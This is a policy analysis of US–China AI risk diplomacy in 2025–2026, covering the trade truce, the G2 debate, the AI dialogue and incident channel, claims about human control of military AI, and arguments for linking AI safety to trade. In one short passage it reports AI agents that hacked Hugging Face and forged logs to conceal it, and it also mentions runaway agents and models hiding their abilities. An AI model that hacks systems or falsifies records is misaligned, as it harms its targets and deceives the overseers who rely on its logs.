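# Prospects for a US–China AI risk deal under Trump and Xi's leader-level dealmaking

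## The Busan meeting, the trade truce and the idea of a G2

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met four times since October 2025, in Busan, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and a fifth meeting is due in Miami in mid-December 2026. They have bargained mostly over tariffs, farm purchases, rare earths and computer chips. In 2026 the two governments also opened talks on the risks of artificial intelligence and planned a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Some observers think this dealmaking could produce a real agreement on AI risk. Others expect the leaders to treat AI as another trade issue and bargain over American chips.

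Trump's approach to Beijing is called transactional diplomacy, in which leaders settle a series of specific exchanges largely between themselves and give little weight to standing rules or alliances. This puts him at odds with much of Washington. According to ChinaFile's *Three Potential Pitfalls of Trump's Approach to China* (2025), many observers credit the first Trump administration with consolidating a bipartisan consensus that China is America's foremost strategic competitor, yet Trump may be the most prominent dissenter from it. A president who sees China as a counterpart might negotiate over sensitive technology, which a government that saw China purely as a rival would be unlikely to do. The result could be more restraint on both sides or simply more chips for China.

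Press reports on AI diplomacy often conflate dialogues, communication channels and deals, which bind governments to very different degrees. In a dialogue, officials exchange views without committing their governments to anything. A communication channel is an agreed line and procedure for passing messages, usually warnings. It can stop a misunderstanding from growing, but it requires governments at most to call and to answer. A deal constrains conduct, and an AI risk deal commits both governments to do something, or refrain from something, to reduce dangers from AI. During the Cold War, the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 was a communication channel that limited no weapons, whereas the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was a deal that capped the missile defences each side could build.

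The US and China use AI chips and rare earths as bargaining pieces because each government controls a supply that the other cannot quickly replace. Training and running a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) takes thousands of specialised processors. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones, and US export controls (government limits on selling goods or technology abroad) determine which of them Chinese buyers may have. China dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and much else. Licences for chips and rare earths also suit leaders who like to deal in person, since a government can usually loosen a licensing rule without new legislation and tighten it again later.

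### What the two governments settled in Busan

The Busan meeting interrupted a month-long escalation. On 29 September 2025 Washington announced a rule extending its export controls to companies at least half owned by a firm on its restricted lists. On 9 October Beijing announced broad new controls on rare-earth exports. Trump then vowed an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and floated curbs on exports to China of goods made with American software, according to a Reuters report carried by gCaptain. Negotiators reached an apparent understanding in Kuala Lumpur the weekend before the summit. Trump and Xi met on 30 October, their first meeting in person since 2019.

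The two sides issued no formal joint text, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, but their early accounts broadly matched. The terms below follow the White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025).

| Subject | China's part | The American part |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspend the rare-earth controls of 9 October; issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Suspend the ownership rule for one year from 10 November 2025 |
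| Tariffs | Suspend all retaliatory tariffs announced since 4 March 2025 | Take 10 percentage points off the tariffs imposed over fentanyl; keep higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026 |
| Farm goods | Buy at least 12 million tonnes of soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years | None listed |
| Fentanyl | Stop shipping certain chemicals to North America | The tariff cut above |
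| Shipping | Remove measures taken in retaliation for a US investigation of Chinese shipbuilding | Suspend the measures arising from that investigation for one year |
| Chip companies | End investigations of US firms in the semiconductor supply chain | None listed |

China's Commerce Ministry described the truce with a different emphasis. In Xinhua's *China unveils outcomes of China-U.S. economic, trade talks in Kuala Lumpur* (2025), its spokesperson began with the tariffs that Washington would cancel or suspend and described China's own steps as corresponding adjustments. Porylo's *China Lays Out Details Of U.S. Agreement* reported that the ministry also linked the suspension of the American ownership rule to the halt in China's October controls. The White House put the two in separate lists.

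The ownership rule was a security measure that governed who could receive restricted American technology, though not which chips Nvidia could sell. Washington suspended it in the same package as soybeans and shipping fees, so American export controls were already part of the trade bargaining in Busan before Trump and Xi had agreed on any talks about AI risk.

AI hardly figured in the Busan meeting. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), the official account (readout) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions it once. Xi listed it among several fields with "good potential" for joint work, after illegal immigration, telecom fraud and money laundering and just before infectious diseases, and wanted the responsible departments to strengthen their dialogue. This was Xi's suggestion, not a joint result. According to the readout, the two presidents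 agreed to cooperate more in "economic, trade, energy and other fields", to encourage exchanges between their peoples and to keep meeting. The White House fact sheet does not mention AI. Neither does Trump's post *Statement on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2025), which covers soybeans, rare earths, fentanyl and Alaskan oil and gas.

The day before the summit, Trump praised Nvidia's Blackwell, the strongest of the chips whose sale to China was in dispute, and hinted that he might raise it with Xi, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025). Afterwards, in remarks that Senate Democrats published as *President Trump Speaks to Reporters on Board Air Force One, 10.30.25* (2025), Trump said that he and Xi had discussed other chips but not the Blackwell. He recalled telling Xi that the matter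 was between China and Nvidia, with the US government as "the arbitrator or the referee". This is a strange description of export controls, because a referee does not make the rules, whereas Washington decides whether the sale is legal. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, added that the American side had concentrated on China's rare-earth controls.

It is also unclear how much Beijing wanted what was on offer. Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had been discouraging domestic firms from using less advanced Nvidia processors that Washington had already approved. Neither government's account of the summit included a Chinese promise on AI safety alongside the talk of chips.

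Trump told reporters that he planned to visit China in April 2026 and to host Xi in the United States some time later. China was also due to host the 2026 summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), and the United States that of the G20, the group of major economies. The leaders could therefore meet up to four times in a year, which is unusually often. AI later reached their agenda because of this schedule more than anything in the Busan terms.

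### The truce and its extension

The mutual suspension of tariffs and export controls became known as the trade truce. Trump called it a one-year deal and predicted that the two countries would extend it "very routinely". Xi sounded more cautious and urged the negotiating teams to finalise the follow-up steps as soon as possible. *Trump boasts after 'amazing' meeting with Xi* (Kurtenbach, 2025) contrasted Trump's enthusiasm with Chinese hints that the trade deal was not yet done.

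As the one-year truce neared its end, it was extended by two months, from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the extension on 23 September 2026, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng and as Xi arrived in Washington. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com staff report, quotes Bessent on exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". Bessent did not promise that deal by January and left open simply continuing the truce. He also complained that China was behind on some of its farm purchases, though not on soybeans.

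Beijing presented the same two months as time to advance talks. The Commerce Ministry said the extension would allow time to evaluate how the two countries were carrying out their arrangement and give companies a "relatively stable and predictable policy environment", according to the Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). The two governments also set up a Board of Trade after the May summit, agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion worth of goods, and arranged Chinese purchases of American coal for 2027 and 2028. The board first met on 13 November, by video, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

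Officials now meet regularly to run the truce, so it does not depend only on the two leaders' moods. But its central terms are still suspensions, which expire less than four weeks after the Miami summit. That gives anyone who wants to attach an AI commitment to the trade deal a deadline. The commitment could also lapse with the rest of the deal, unless the two governments arranged for it to continue separately.

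### "G2"

Shortly before the Busan talks, Trump wrote on Truth Social: "The G2 WILL BE CONVENING SHORTLY!" A few days later he wrote of a "G2 meeting" that would lead to "everlasting peace and success", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also used the term. Tang (2025) pointed out in *Trump's seemingly offhand reference to a 'G2' hands status to China* that Washington had rejected the term for at least a decade, including during Trump's first term.

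G2 stands for Group of Two, a name modelled on the G7 and G20. The American economist C. Fred Bergsten proposed the idea in the mid-2000s. *Assessing the Strategic and Economic Dialogue* (Bergsten 2012), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, dates the proposal to 2004 and describes it as an informal arrangement to help steer the world economy. Bergsten reasoned that progress on most important global economic issues, such as exchange rates and trade rules, requires the two largest economies to agree. Bergsten cared more about regular cooperation than the name, and wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2008 that it would be "impolitic" for either government to use the term in public. A hostile commentary on the Rising Powers Initiative's site quotes that remark and objects that Bergsten would make China, in place of America's democratic allies, the main partner in managing the world economy.

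Trump did in public what Bergsten had advised against, but Bergsten was pleased. Bergsten told Tang that he took Trump's post as shorthand for the two biggest economies meeting to discuss global economic issues, and that the G2 idea had never meant dictating to everyone else.

The Chinese government has avoided the term "G2" while accepting much of the status it implies. When an Indian journalist raised the term the day after the summit, spokesman Guo Jiakun neither adopted nor rejected it. He repeated Xi's line that the two countries could jointly shoulder their responsibility as major countries, then reaffirmed China's commitment to multilateralism and the developing world, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 31, 2025* (2025). By March 2026 the government's position was firmer. When the American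 broadcaster NBC asked Foreign Minister Wang Yi about a G2 by name, he rejected the idea, as Meng, Xu-Pan and Gao reported in *China's FM rejects the idea of G2* (2026). The official summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Multipolarity is what the international landscape should look like* (2026), omits the term but reports that Wang dismissed the logic "that the world can be run by major countries".

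Chinese commentators have been less guarded. Tang quotes a popular nationalist blog as concluding that the United States had accepted a bipolar world and that Europe, Japan and India no longer mattered much. In July 2026 the political scientist Zheng Yongnian, whom the South China Morning Post described as a top Beijing adviser, argued that a G2 already existed in practice and that the two governments should formalise it (Wang, 2026, *Formal China-US G2 framework key to world peace*).

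Beijing has material reasons for its official reticence. Feng (2026), in *Why China won't share the world with Trump and Putin*, argues that China's standing at the United Nations depends on the small and medium-sized states that vote with it, and that dividing the world among great powers would cost China's export economy access to most of its markets. After Xi hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin together in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Communist Party's *People's Daily* rejected comparisons with the Yalta conference of 1945, where the wartime allies settled much of the postwar order. Xi will therefore probably welcome equal rank with Washington but avoid anything that looks like joint rule. An AI agreement that the two leaders announced without consulting other countries would fit poorly with that position.

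America's partners feared such agreements. Mira Rapp-Hooper, an Asia official in the Biden administration, told Tang that allies would worry about Trump cutting deals with China at their expense, and that the term "G2" is very unpopular in Japan, Australia and India. Kurt Campbell, a deputy secretary of state under Biden, recalled that China had used the earlier version of the idea to make its neighbours feel insecure. Indian writers have been blunter. Chellaney (2026), in *What a Sino-American G2 would mean for Asian security*, considers a G2 highly unstable and more likely to leave Asia dominated by one power than balanced between two. Sharma (2026), in *US-China Ties*, read Xi's September visit as a sign that only China matters to Washington now, because no other country can truly hurt the United States.

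For AI, the G2 label supports two different expectations. One follows from the argument for a G2 as Brookings' *The United States and China* (2011) summarised it, that only these two countries could supply the global public goods the world required, meaning benefits that reach everyone whether or not they contributed. Safety from the worst AI accidents would be such a good. Companies in the United States and China build most of the frontier models, so limits that bound only one of the two countries would leave much of the danger in place and give the other a lead. The Straits Times' *Can a G-2 order work in a multilateral world?* (2026), an essay by Kishore Mahbubani and Li Li, makes the general case in a form that Beijing could accept, calling for the two powers to coordinate and lead on pressing global challenges without "co-hegemony". The argument gives Washington and Beijing a good reason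 to want an AI settlement, since none can work without them, but it is not evidence that they will reach one.

The other expectation is that "G2" signals status and has no policy behind it. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Tang that the term implies two peers whose positions deserve equal weight. Beijing had wanted that recognition for years, and Trump granted it in a social media post. Neither government's published account of Busan lists anything received in return, which would be odd for a dealmaker if the term was part of a plan. DW's *Trump-Xi talks buy time not trust over trade dispute* (2025) called the whole summit "more show than substance".

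That verdict was too harsh on trade, given the list of tariff cuts, tonnages and dates, but about right on AI. The soybean promise specified an amount for each year to 2028, while AI got only a remark about potential. Busan alone therefore supports the sceptics, but it was only the first meeting, and the presidents had much more time for AI in 2026. Washington has since come closer to acting as though a G2 existed. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said that the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda and was treating the summit largely as a setting for the two leaders.

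### The meetings, October 2025 to December 2026

- **30 October 2025, Busan.** Trump and Xi settle the trade truce.
- **May 2026, Beijing.** Trump makes a state visit, first planned for 31 March to 2 April according to ThePrint, and flies home on 15 May, the date of Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One, 5.15.26* (2026).
- **September 2026, Washington.** Xi makes a state visit. Trump greets him at the airport on his arrival on 23 September, a rare gesture according to IANS's *US, China extend trade truce to January 10 ahead of Trump-Xi meet* (2026).
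- **19 November 2026, Shenzhen.** The two meet for about an hour on the sidelines of the APEC summit and also hold three-way talks with Putin.
- **14–15 December 2026, Miami.** The G20 summit is still to come. Trump has said that Xi will attend, as Interfax reported in *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) on 5 December.

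## What Trump and Xi have agreed on AI in 2026

In texts published this year, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Bessent says the two presidents also agreed in Shenzhen that humans must take part in major military decisions, but neither government has published a text of that agreement. It is the only one of the three that would count as an AI risk deal, because it would restrict what a government may do.

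### From Mythos to the Beijing summit

Trump's second administration did not continue the AI dialogue with China that began under Biden, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts. The two governments had held one round, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, which produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on chips.

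Washington's attitude changed after April 2026, when the American company Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Shortly before Trump left for Beijing, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported quiet discussions about reviving talks on an emergency channel and traced them to alarm over Mythos in both capitals. One person it quoted had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the Geneva dialogue and found it uninterested, but said, "That's all changed in the past few weeks." Anthropic reportedly refused to give Beijing access to the model, but the officials behind this account attributed the change to the model's debut.

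Mythos gave the US and Chinese governments a reason to talk about AI, and a state visit where they could do so was already scheduled. Bessent's own explanation is consistent with this. In a CNBC interview around the time of the summit, which Geopolitechs transcribed, he described Mythos as a sudden jump in capability and then turned to the coming talks with China.

The preparations were fairly specific. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of 6 May that the two capitals were weighing an official AI dialogue, with Bessent leading for the United States. American media named three topics for the summit, which The Wire China lists with the caution that neither government had confirmed them:

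- unexpected behaviour by AI systems
- autonomous weapons
- misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, meaning groups such as criminals and terrorists

The summit itself settled much less. On 19 May, four days after Trump flew home, the Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments on the subject. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) contains this announcement, which is the official text of what was agreed in Beijing. It gives no date, agenda or participants for the dialogue. The White House had made no formal announcement of its own by then.

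Bessent went further on CNBC, saying that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to "make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". The passages on AI that the two governments published in September contain no such protocol. It would have been a real commitment, because a government that promised to keep frontier models away from criminals would have to make its companies guard them against theft and decide what to do about models that developers publish for anyone to download.

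Trump sounded less sure that guardrails were possible. He told Fox News that he wanted some but that it was "a little hard" to propose them while the two countries were competing.

The Beijing summit did not produce a signed AI safety pact, although some accounts have since credited it with one. In September, Stan (2026) wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the May discussions had led to no signature. The leaders agreed to hold talks, but their officials did not do so until four months later.

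### New York: AI joins the trade talks

Expectations for those talks were modest. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. By early September, Washington wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, Chen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. It had also suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks.

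In July, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built on OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and forged logs to hide what they had done. OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed this in late August.

Chen also reported that Beijing was considering Ding Xuexiang or Vice Premier He Lifeng to lead its side. Ding, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body, coordinates policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. He Lifeng is Bessent's usual counterpart in the trade talks. Beijing sent He Lifeng, who met Bessent and Trade Representative Greer in New York on Sunday 20 September. They discussed trade and "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

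Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting more exactly, as the two sides' first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two countries had also discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier, but diplomats and security officials ran those talks. In New York, the officials responsible for tariffs and soybeans took up AI in the same round of meetings. This does not prove that either side exchanged concessions on AI for concessions on trade, but it would make such a deal easy to arrange.

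Bessent said afterwards that the officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*). He also announced that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November to discuss AI's dangers and an emergency hotline, with the aim of reaching a shared view on major risks such as runaway agents (Sing Tao Daily, 2026, *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制*). Officials had therefore put forward the main AI results of the Washington summit before Xi arrived.

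### Washington: two texts and a disputed name

The White House and China's cabinet, the State Council, published separate accounts of the September summit within a day of each other. The American account is *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The wording below is as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| Point | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
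|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The sides agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |

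The texts are so close that the negotiators probably worked from a common draft. Washington's text treats the dialogue as already existing, while Beijing's records an agreement to create it. "By November" would have allowed an earlier session, unlike "in November". These differences hardly matter, because both texts provide only for an exchange of views.

Trump told the United Nations that week that the US government would call AI "super intelligence" in all its documents. The White House then announced that both countries had agreed to the term, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump had written only that Xi "seemed to like" the name, in a post quoted in *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China's Xi* (2026).

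The Chinese government has kept using the old term, "AI". Its summary of the summit uses it throughout the passage on the dialogue, and so does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). On 28 September, Guo Jiakun offered to keep up exchanges through an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", as Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) rendered it. It is more likely that the White House mistook politeness for consent than that Xi accepted a new term his officials then declined to use.

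Washington uses "SI" to mean AI, so the two names refer to the same technology. Researchers, though, usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, a definition that would exclude today's models from the dialogue. The episode matters more as a reason to be cautious about American accounts of what Xi has accepted, because the most important claim from Shenzhen also rests on an American account.

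*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Greer said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments". His statement can be reconciled with the White House text because Bessent had worked on the incident channel in New York the weekend before, and the presidents then endorsed it. Trump said that he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is".

ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs in the wider talks but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Published accounts describe this memorandum separately from the AI channel and do not mention AI in connection with it.

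Chen reported that China had also signed the American-backed Carolina Principles earlier that month, at a G20 innovation meeting in North Carolina. The principles discourage countries from writing rules specifically for AI. Washington and Beijing could therefore agree in public on regulating AI less while they were still working out how to discuss its dangers. The principles are not a bilateral deal, and they do not forbid one on AI risk.

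### What the incident channel lacks

If an AI system escaped its operators' control and began attacking computers across borders, the government that found out first could use the channel to tell the other that this was an accident. The other government would then be less likely to mistake it for a deliberate attack. The two governments have agreed to build the channel, but Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give.

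A Chinese account explains why. 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster (its name is Yuyuan Tantian in the Latin alphabet), cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations. Time had been very short, so the two sides left the concrete questions for November. The commentary sets out what they would need to settle:

- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
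- which incidents a government must report, and how quickly
- what information it must share
- what follows if it fails to report

The Hugging Face attack shows why these details matter. OpenAI's AI agents attacked another American company, and the public learned of it about a month later. The September texts don't specify whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing or, if so, whether the deadline would have run from the first suspicious log entry or from OpenAI's conclusion that its agents were responsible. For now, each government can decide for itself whether an incident is serious enough to call the other.

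Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that even a well-designed channel works only after something has gone wrong, and that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent had moved some way towards that subject two weeks earlier.

### Shenzhen: human control, in two versions

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit group in New York, that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He confirmed that they had agreed to establish the incident channel, but did not confirm that it was working. The plan included no commitment to slow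 AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Exchanging testing methods could be useful even between rivals. For instance, an American laboratory that could detect when a model was hiding its abilities might be safer if Chinese laboratories could do the same. But an exchange would not necessarily oblige either side to use the methods or to hold back a model that failed. Bessent said only that he "expected" the exchange to happen.

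In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi had set a broader aim for the two countries, to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Neither the May announcement nor the September texts mention rules or standards.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the Chinese readout from Xinhua. The readout devotes one sentence to Xi's position on AI. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks, and should ensure that it "always remains under human control". The readout presents this as Xi's proposal, although it reports that both sides agreed on an action plan for their overall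 relationship. Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The readout does not mention weapons, armed forces or military decisions in connection with AI.

Bessent was much more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also says that he ranked the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip and said competition over AI would not affect it.

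Bessent's two sentences describe different rules. The first covers any military decision, which would include a single drone choosing a single target. The second covers only major actions, as does his later statement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the narrower rule, a general could approve an offensive and then leave every choice of target to software. "Involved" is also a weak word, because a person who has a few seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

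China's readout therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the military understanding. Xi's phrase about human control is broad enough to include the armed forces, and autonomous weapons were reportedly on the agenda as early as May. The two presidents probably said something in Shenzhen close to what Bessent described. They are much less likely to have settled a rule, given that Bessent's wording has shifted and Beijing has been silent on the point. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

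The phrase "minimum guardrails" has become associated with the Shenzhen talks, but it appears in neither Bessent's quoted remarks nor the Chinese readout. The closest wording is in the Reuters report, which mentions human involvement "and other safeguards" without listing them. Until one of the governments says what the guardrails are, the phrase adds nothing to Bessent's statement.

### The nuclear pledge of 2024

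Joe Biden and Xi made a firmer promise at their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed the need to keep decisions on the use of nuclear weapons under human control. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed, in formal political language, that AI should not decide on nuclear strikes by itself. In mid-2026 Asia Society still considered it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

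The pledge was easy to make because it was a political statement rather than a treaty and covered a decision that neither government is likely to want to hand to a machine. But its subject was clear, and "human control over the decision" requires more than human involvement in it.

The Shenzhen understanding would extend the principle from nuclear weapons to all major military operations. This would be a significant advance but also harder to accept, because armed forces have far more reason to automate conventional warfare, where speed wins engagements. A promise that broad would normally need definitions and at least one sentence that both governments had approved, but so far the only public account of it is Bessent's television interview.

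### Whether the dialogue met in November

Both September texts set the next exchange for November 2026, which has passed. No public account shows that the SI Dialogue met, and neither government has named any attendees. Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which is different from holding a session of it. On 24 November, five days after the summit, Caixin still reported that the next round was due that month.

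The dialogue missed its first deadline unless the officials met privately or either government counts a conversation on the sidelines of the summit as the promised exchange. No answers have been published to the questions the Chinese side reportedly left for November, including which incidents to report and how fast.

The table gives the position on 6 December 2026.

| Item | Source | Status | What it obliges anyone to do |
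|---|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI (Beijing, May) | Chinese spokesman, in Xinhua | Officials held talks in New York on 20 September | Hold talks |
| "Protocol" to keep models from non-state actors (May) | Bessent, in Geopolitechs | No published follow-up | Nothing |
| SI Dialogue (Washington, September) | Both governments' texts, in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* | No public evidence of the November session | Exchange views |
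| Incident channel (September) | The same two texts | Agreed; no report that it is working | Set up the channel; no published duty to report any particular incident |
| "Super intelligence" as the shared name (September) | White House, in Berkowitz | China still uses "AI" for the dialogue | Nothing |
| Exchange of testing practices (November) | Bessent's speech, in The Straits Times | An American expectation | Nothing |
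| AI "under human control" (Shenzhen, November) | Chinese readout, in Xiong | Xi's proposal | Nothing |
| Humans involved in major military decisions (November) | Bessent's interview, in AsiaOne | No published text; absent from China's readout | If Bessent is right, keep a human involved in launching major operations |
| Human control over nuclear use (Lima, 2024) | Biden and Xi's pledge, in Geopolitechs | Formal political pledge | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands |

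## The case for putting AI safety into a wider bargain

Some writers want Washington and Beijing to settle AI safety as part of a wider bargain that also covers trade, chips or security. Each government could then offer concessions in exchange for promises that the other would not otherwise make. Scholars of negotiation call it issue linkage when agreement on one subject depends on agreement on another.

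The case has four premises. Only Trump and Xi can overrule officials who each protect a single subject. A president with a hawkish record can win voters' support for a deal that a more conciliatory one could not. Trump wants visible achievements. And a package can succeed where separate talks have failed, because it gives both governments something they want. Few advocates accept all four. Advocates of a grand bargain with China tend to give AI a small place in it, while advocates of an ambitious AI agreement tend to leave trade out.

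### Who wants a bargain

*The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China* (Wu, 2025) sets out the broadest version of the bargain. Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, published it in *Foreign Affairs* two months after the Busan meeting. Under Wu's proposal, China would buy more American goods, while the United States would loosen its export controls and take civilian companies such as Huawei off its restricted list. If Washington relaxed its limits on technology, Beijing could show similar restraint over rare earths. Washington would also use its leverage to keep Taiwan from moving towards formal independence, and Beijing would reduce its military activity around the island.

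AI appears in Wu's plan only as a subject for talks, alongside nuclear, space and cyber threats. The plan is close to chips for trade, in which Washington eases its controls in return for economic concessions and gets no safety commitment. To get one, Washington would have to offer something else, because the plan already trades the easing of American controls for purchases and rare earths.

Tangen (2026) conceded that many analysts had perhaps been wrong to think the decline in US–China relations was irreversible. The column, *The Emergence of a 'Grand Bargain'*, appeared in the state-run *Beijing Review* ten days after Trump left Beijing in May 2026.

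In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump Can Totally Reshape AI Race During China Visit. Here’s How*, independent AI researcher Patrick Dugan proposes one deal covering AI safety, chips and security. Dugan argues that the Chinese Communist Party does not want superintelligence and only fears that it needs it to compete. Trump could therefore offer Xi terms on "Taiwan exports" (presumably the advanced chips made there) and on the geopolitical balance. The two countries would jointly fund a task force against rogue AI swarms and cyberterrorism, and define a safety pledge covering robotics and self-improving AI research. Dugan does not say how many chips Taiwan would export or what the pledge would forbid.

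### What leaders can do that officials cannot

The Geneva talks of 2024 are the best evidence that officials struggle to reach an AI risk deal by themselves. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank (2026), Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Technical experts do not issue export licences, so they could not have offered what the Chinese wanted. The Biden administration did not want to lift the controls either, and Carnegie thinks Washington should still refuse to trade chips for safety.

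A president can link AI and trade, and Trump has already shown that he will override the usual policy on China. Before the Beijing summit, a National Committee on American Foreign Policy paper (NCAFP, 2026) noted that he had held back new export controls and delayed shows of support for Taiwan that would annoy Xi. He Lifeng and Bessent already handle both AI and trade, and could put them into a single text if their leaders told them to.

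But even if both presidents are ready to approve a deal, somebody still has to work out the details, such as what counts as a dangerous model. NCAFP thought a significant deal unlikely in May because the two sides had not done enough of this work. The problem persisted into September, when, by the Chinese account, the negotiators ran out of time even to decide which AI incidents to report.

### Selling a deal at home

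According to an old saying, only Nixon could go to China. Richard Nixon was a fervent anti-communist, so voters trusted his opening to Beijing more than they would have trusted the same step from a dove, a leader known for compromise. Political scientists call this the hawk's advantage.

In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the saying in a series of survey experiments and found that hawks are better placed at home to start a reconciliation. Mattes and Weeks (2018) describes one experiment for general readers. In April and May 2017, the researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens about a fictional President Richards, in office in 2027. They randomly described him as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. In the scenario, relations with China were very tense, with the Arctic as a flashpoint. Half the respondents read that Richards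 had removed troops and cancelled military exercises there, and the other half read that he had changed nothing. Respondents then said whether they approved of how he was doing his job.

Conciliation was unpopular whichever kind of president tried it. Compared with changing nothing, it raised disapproval of a dove by 35 percentage points and of a hawk by only 12, giving the hawk a 23-point advantage. Respondents who then learned that China had exploited the gesture punished both kinds of president, the dove more heavily. If they learned that China had responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval while the dove still lost some. Respondents were more confident that a hawk's concession served the national interest, and more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate.

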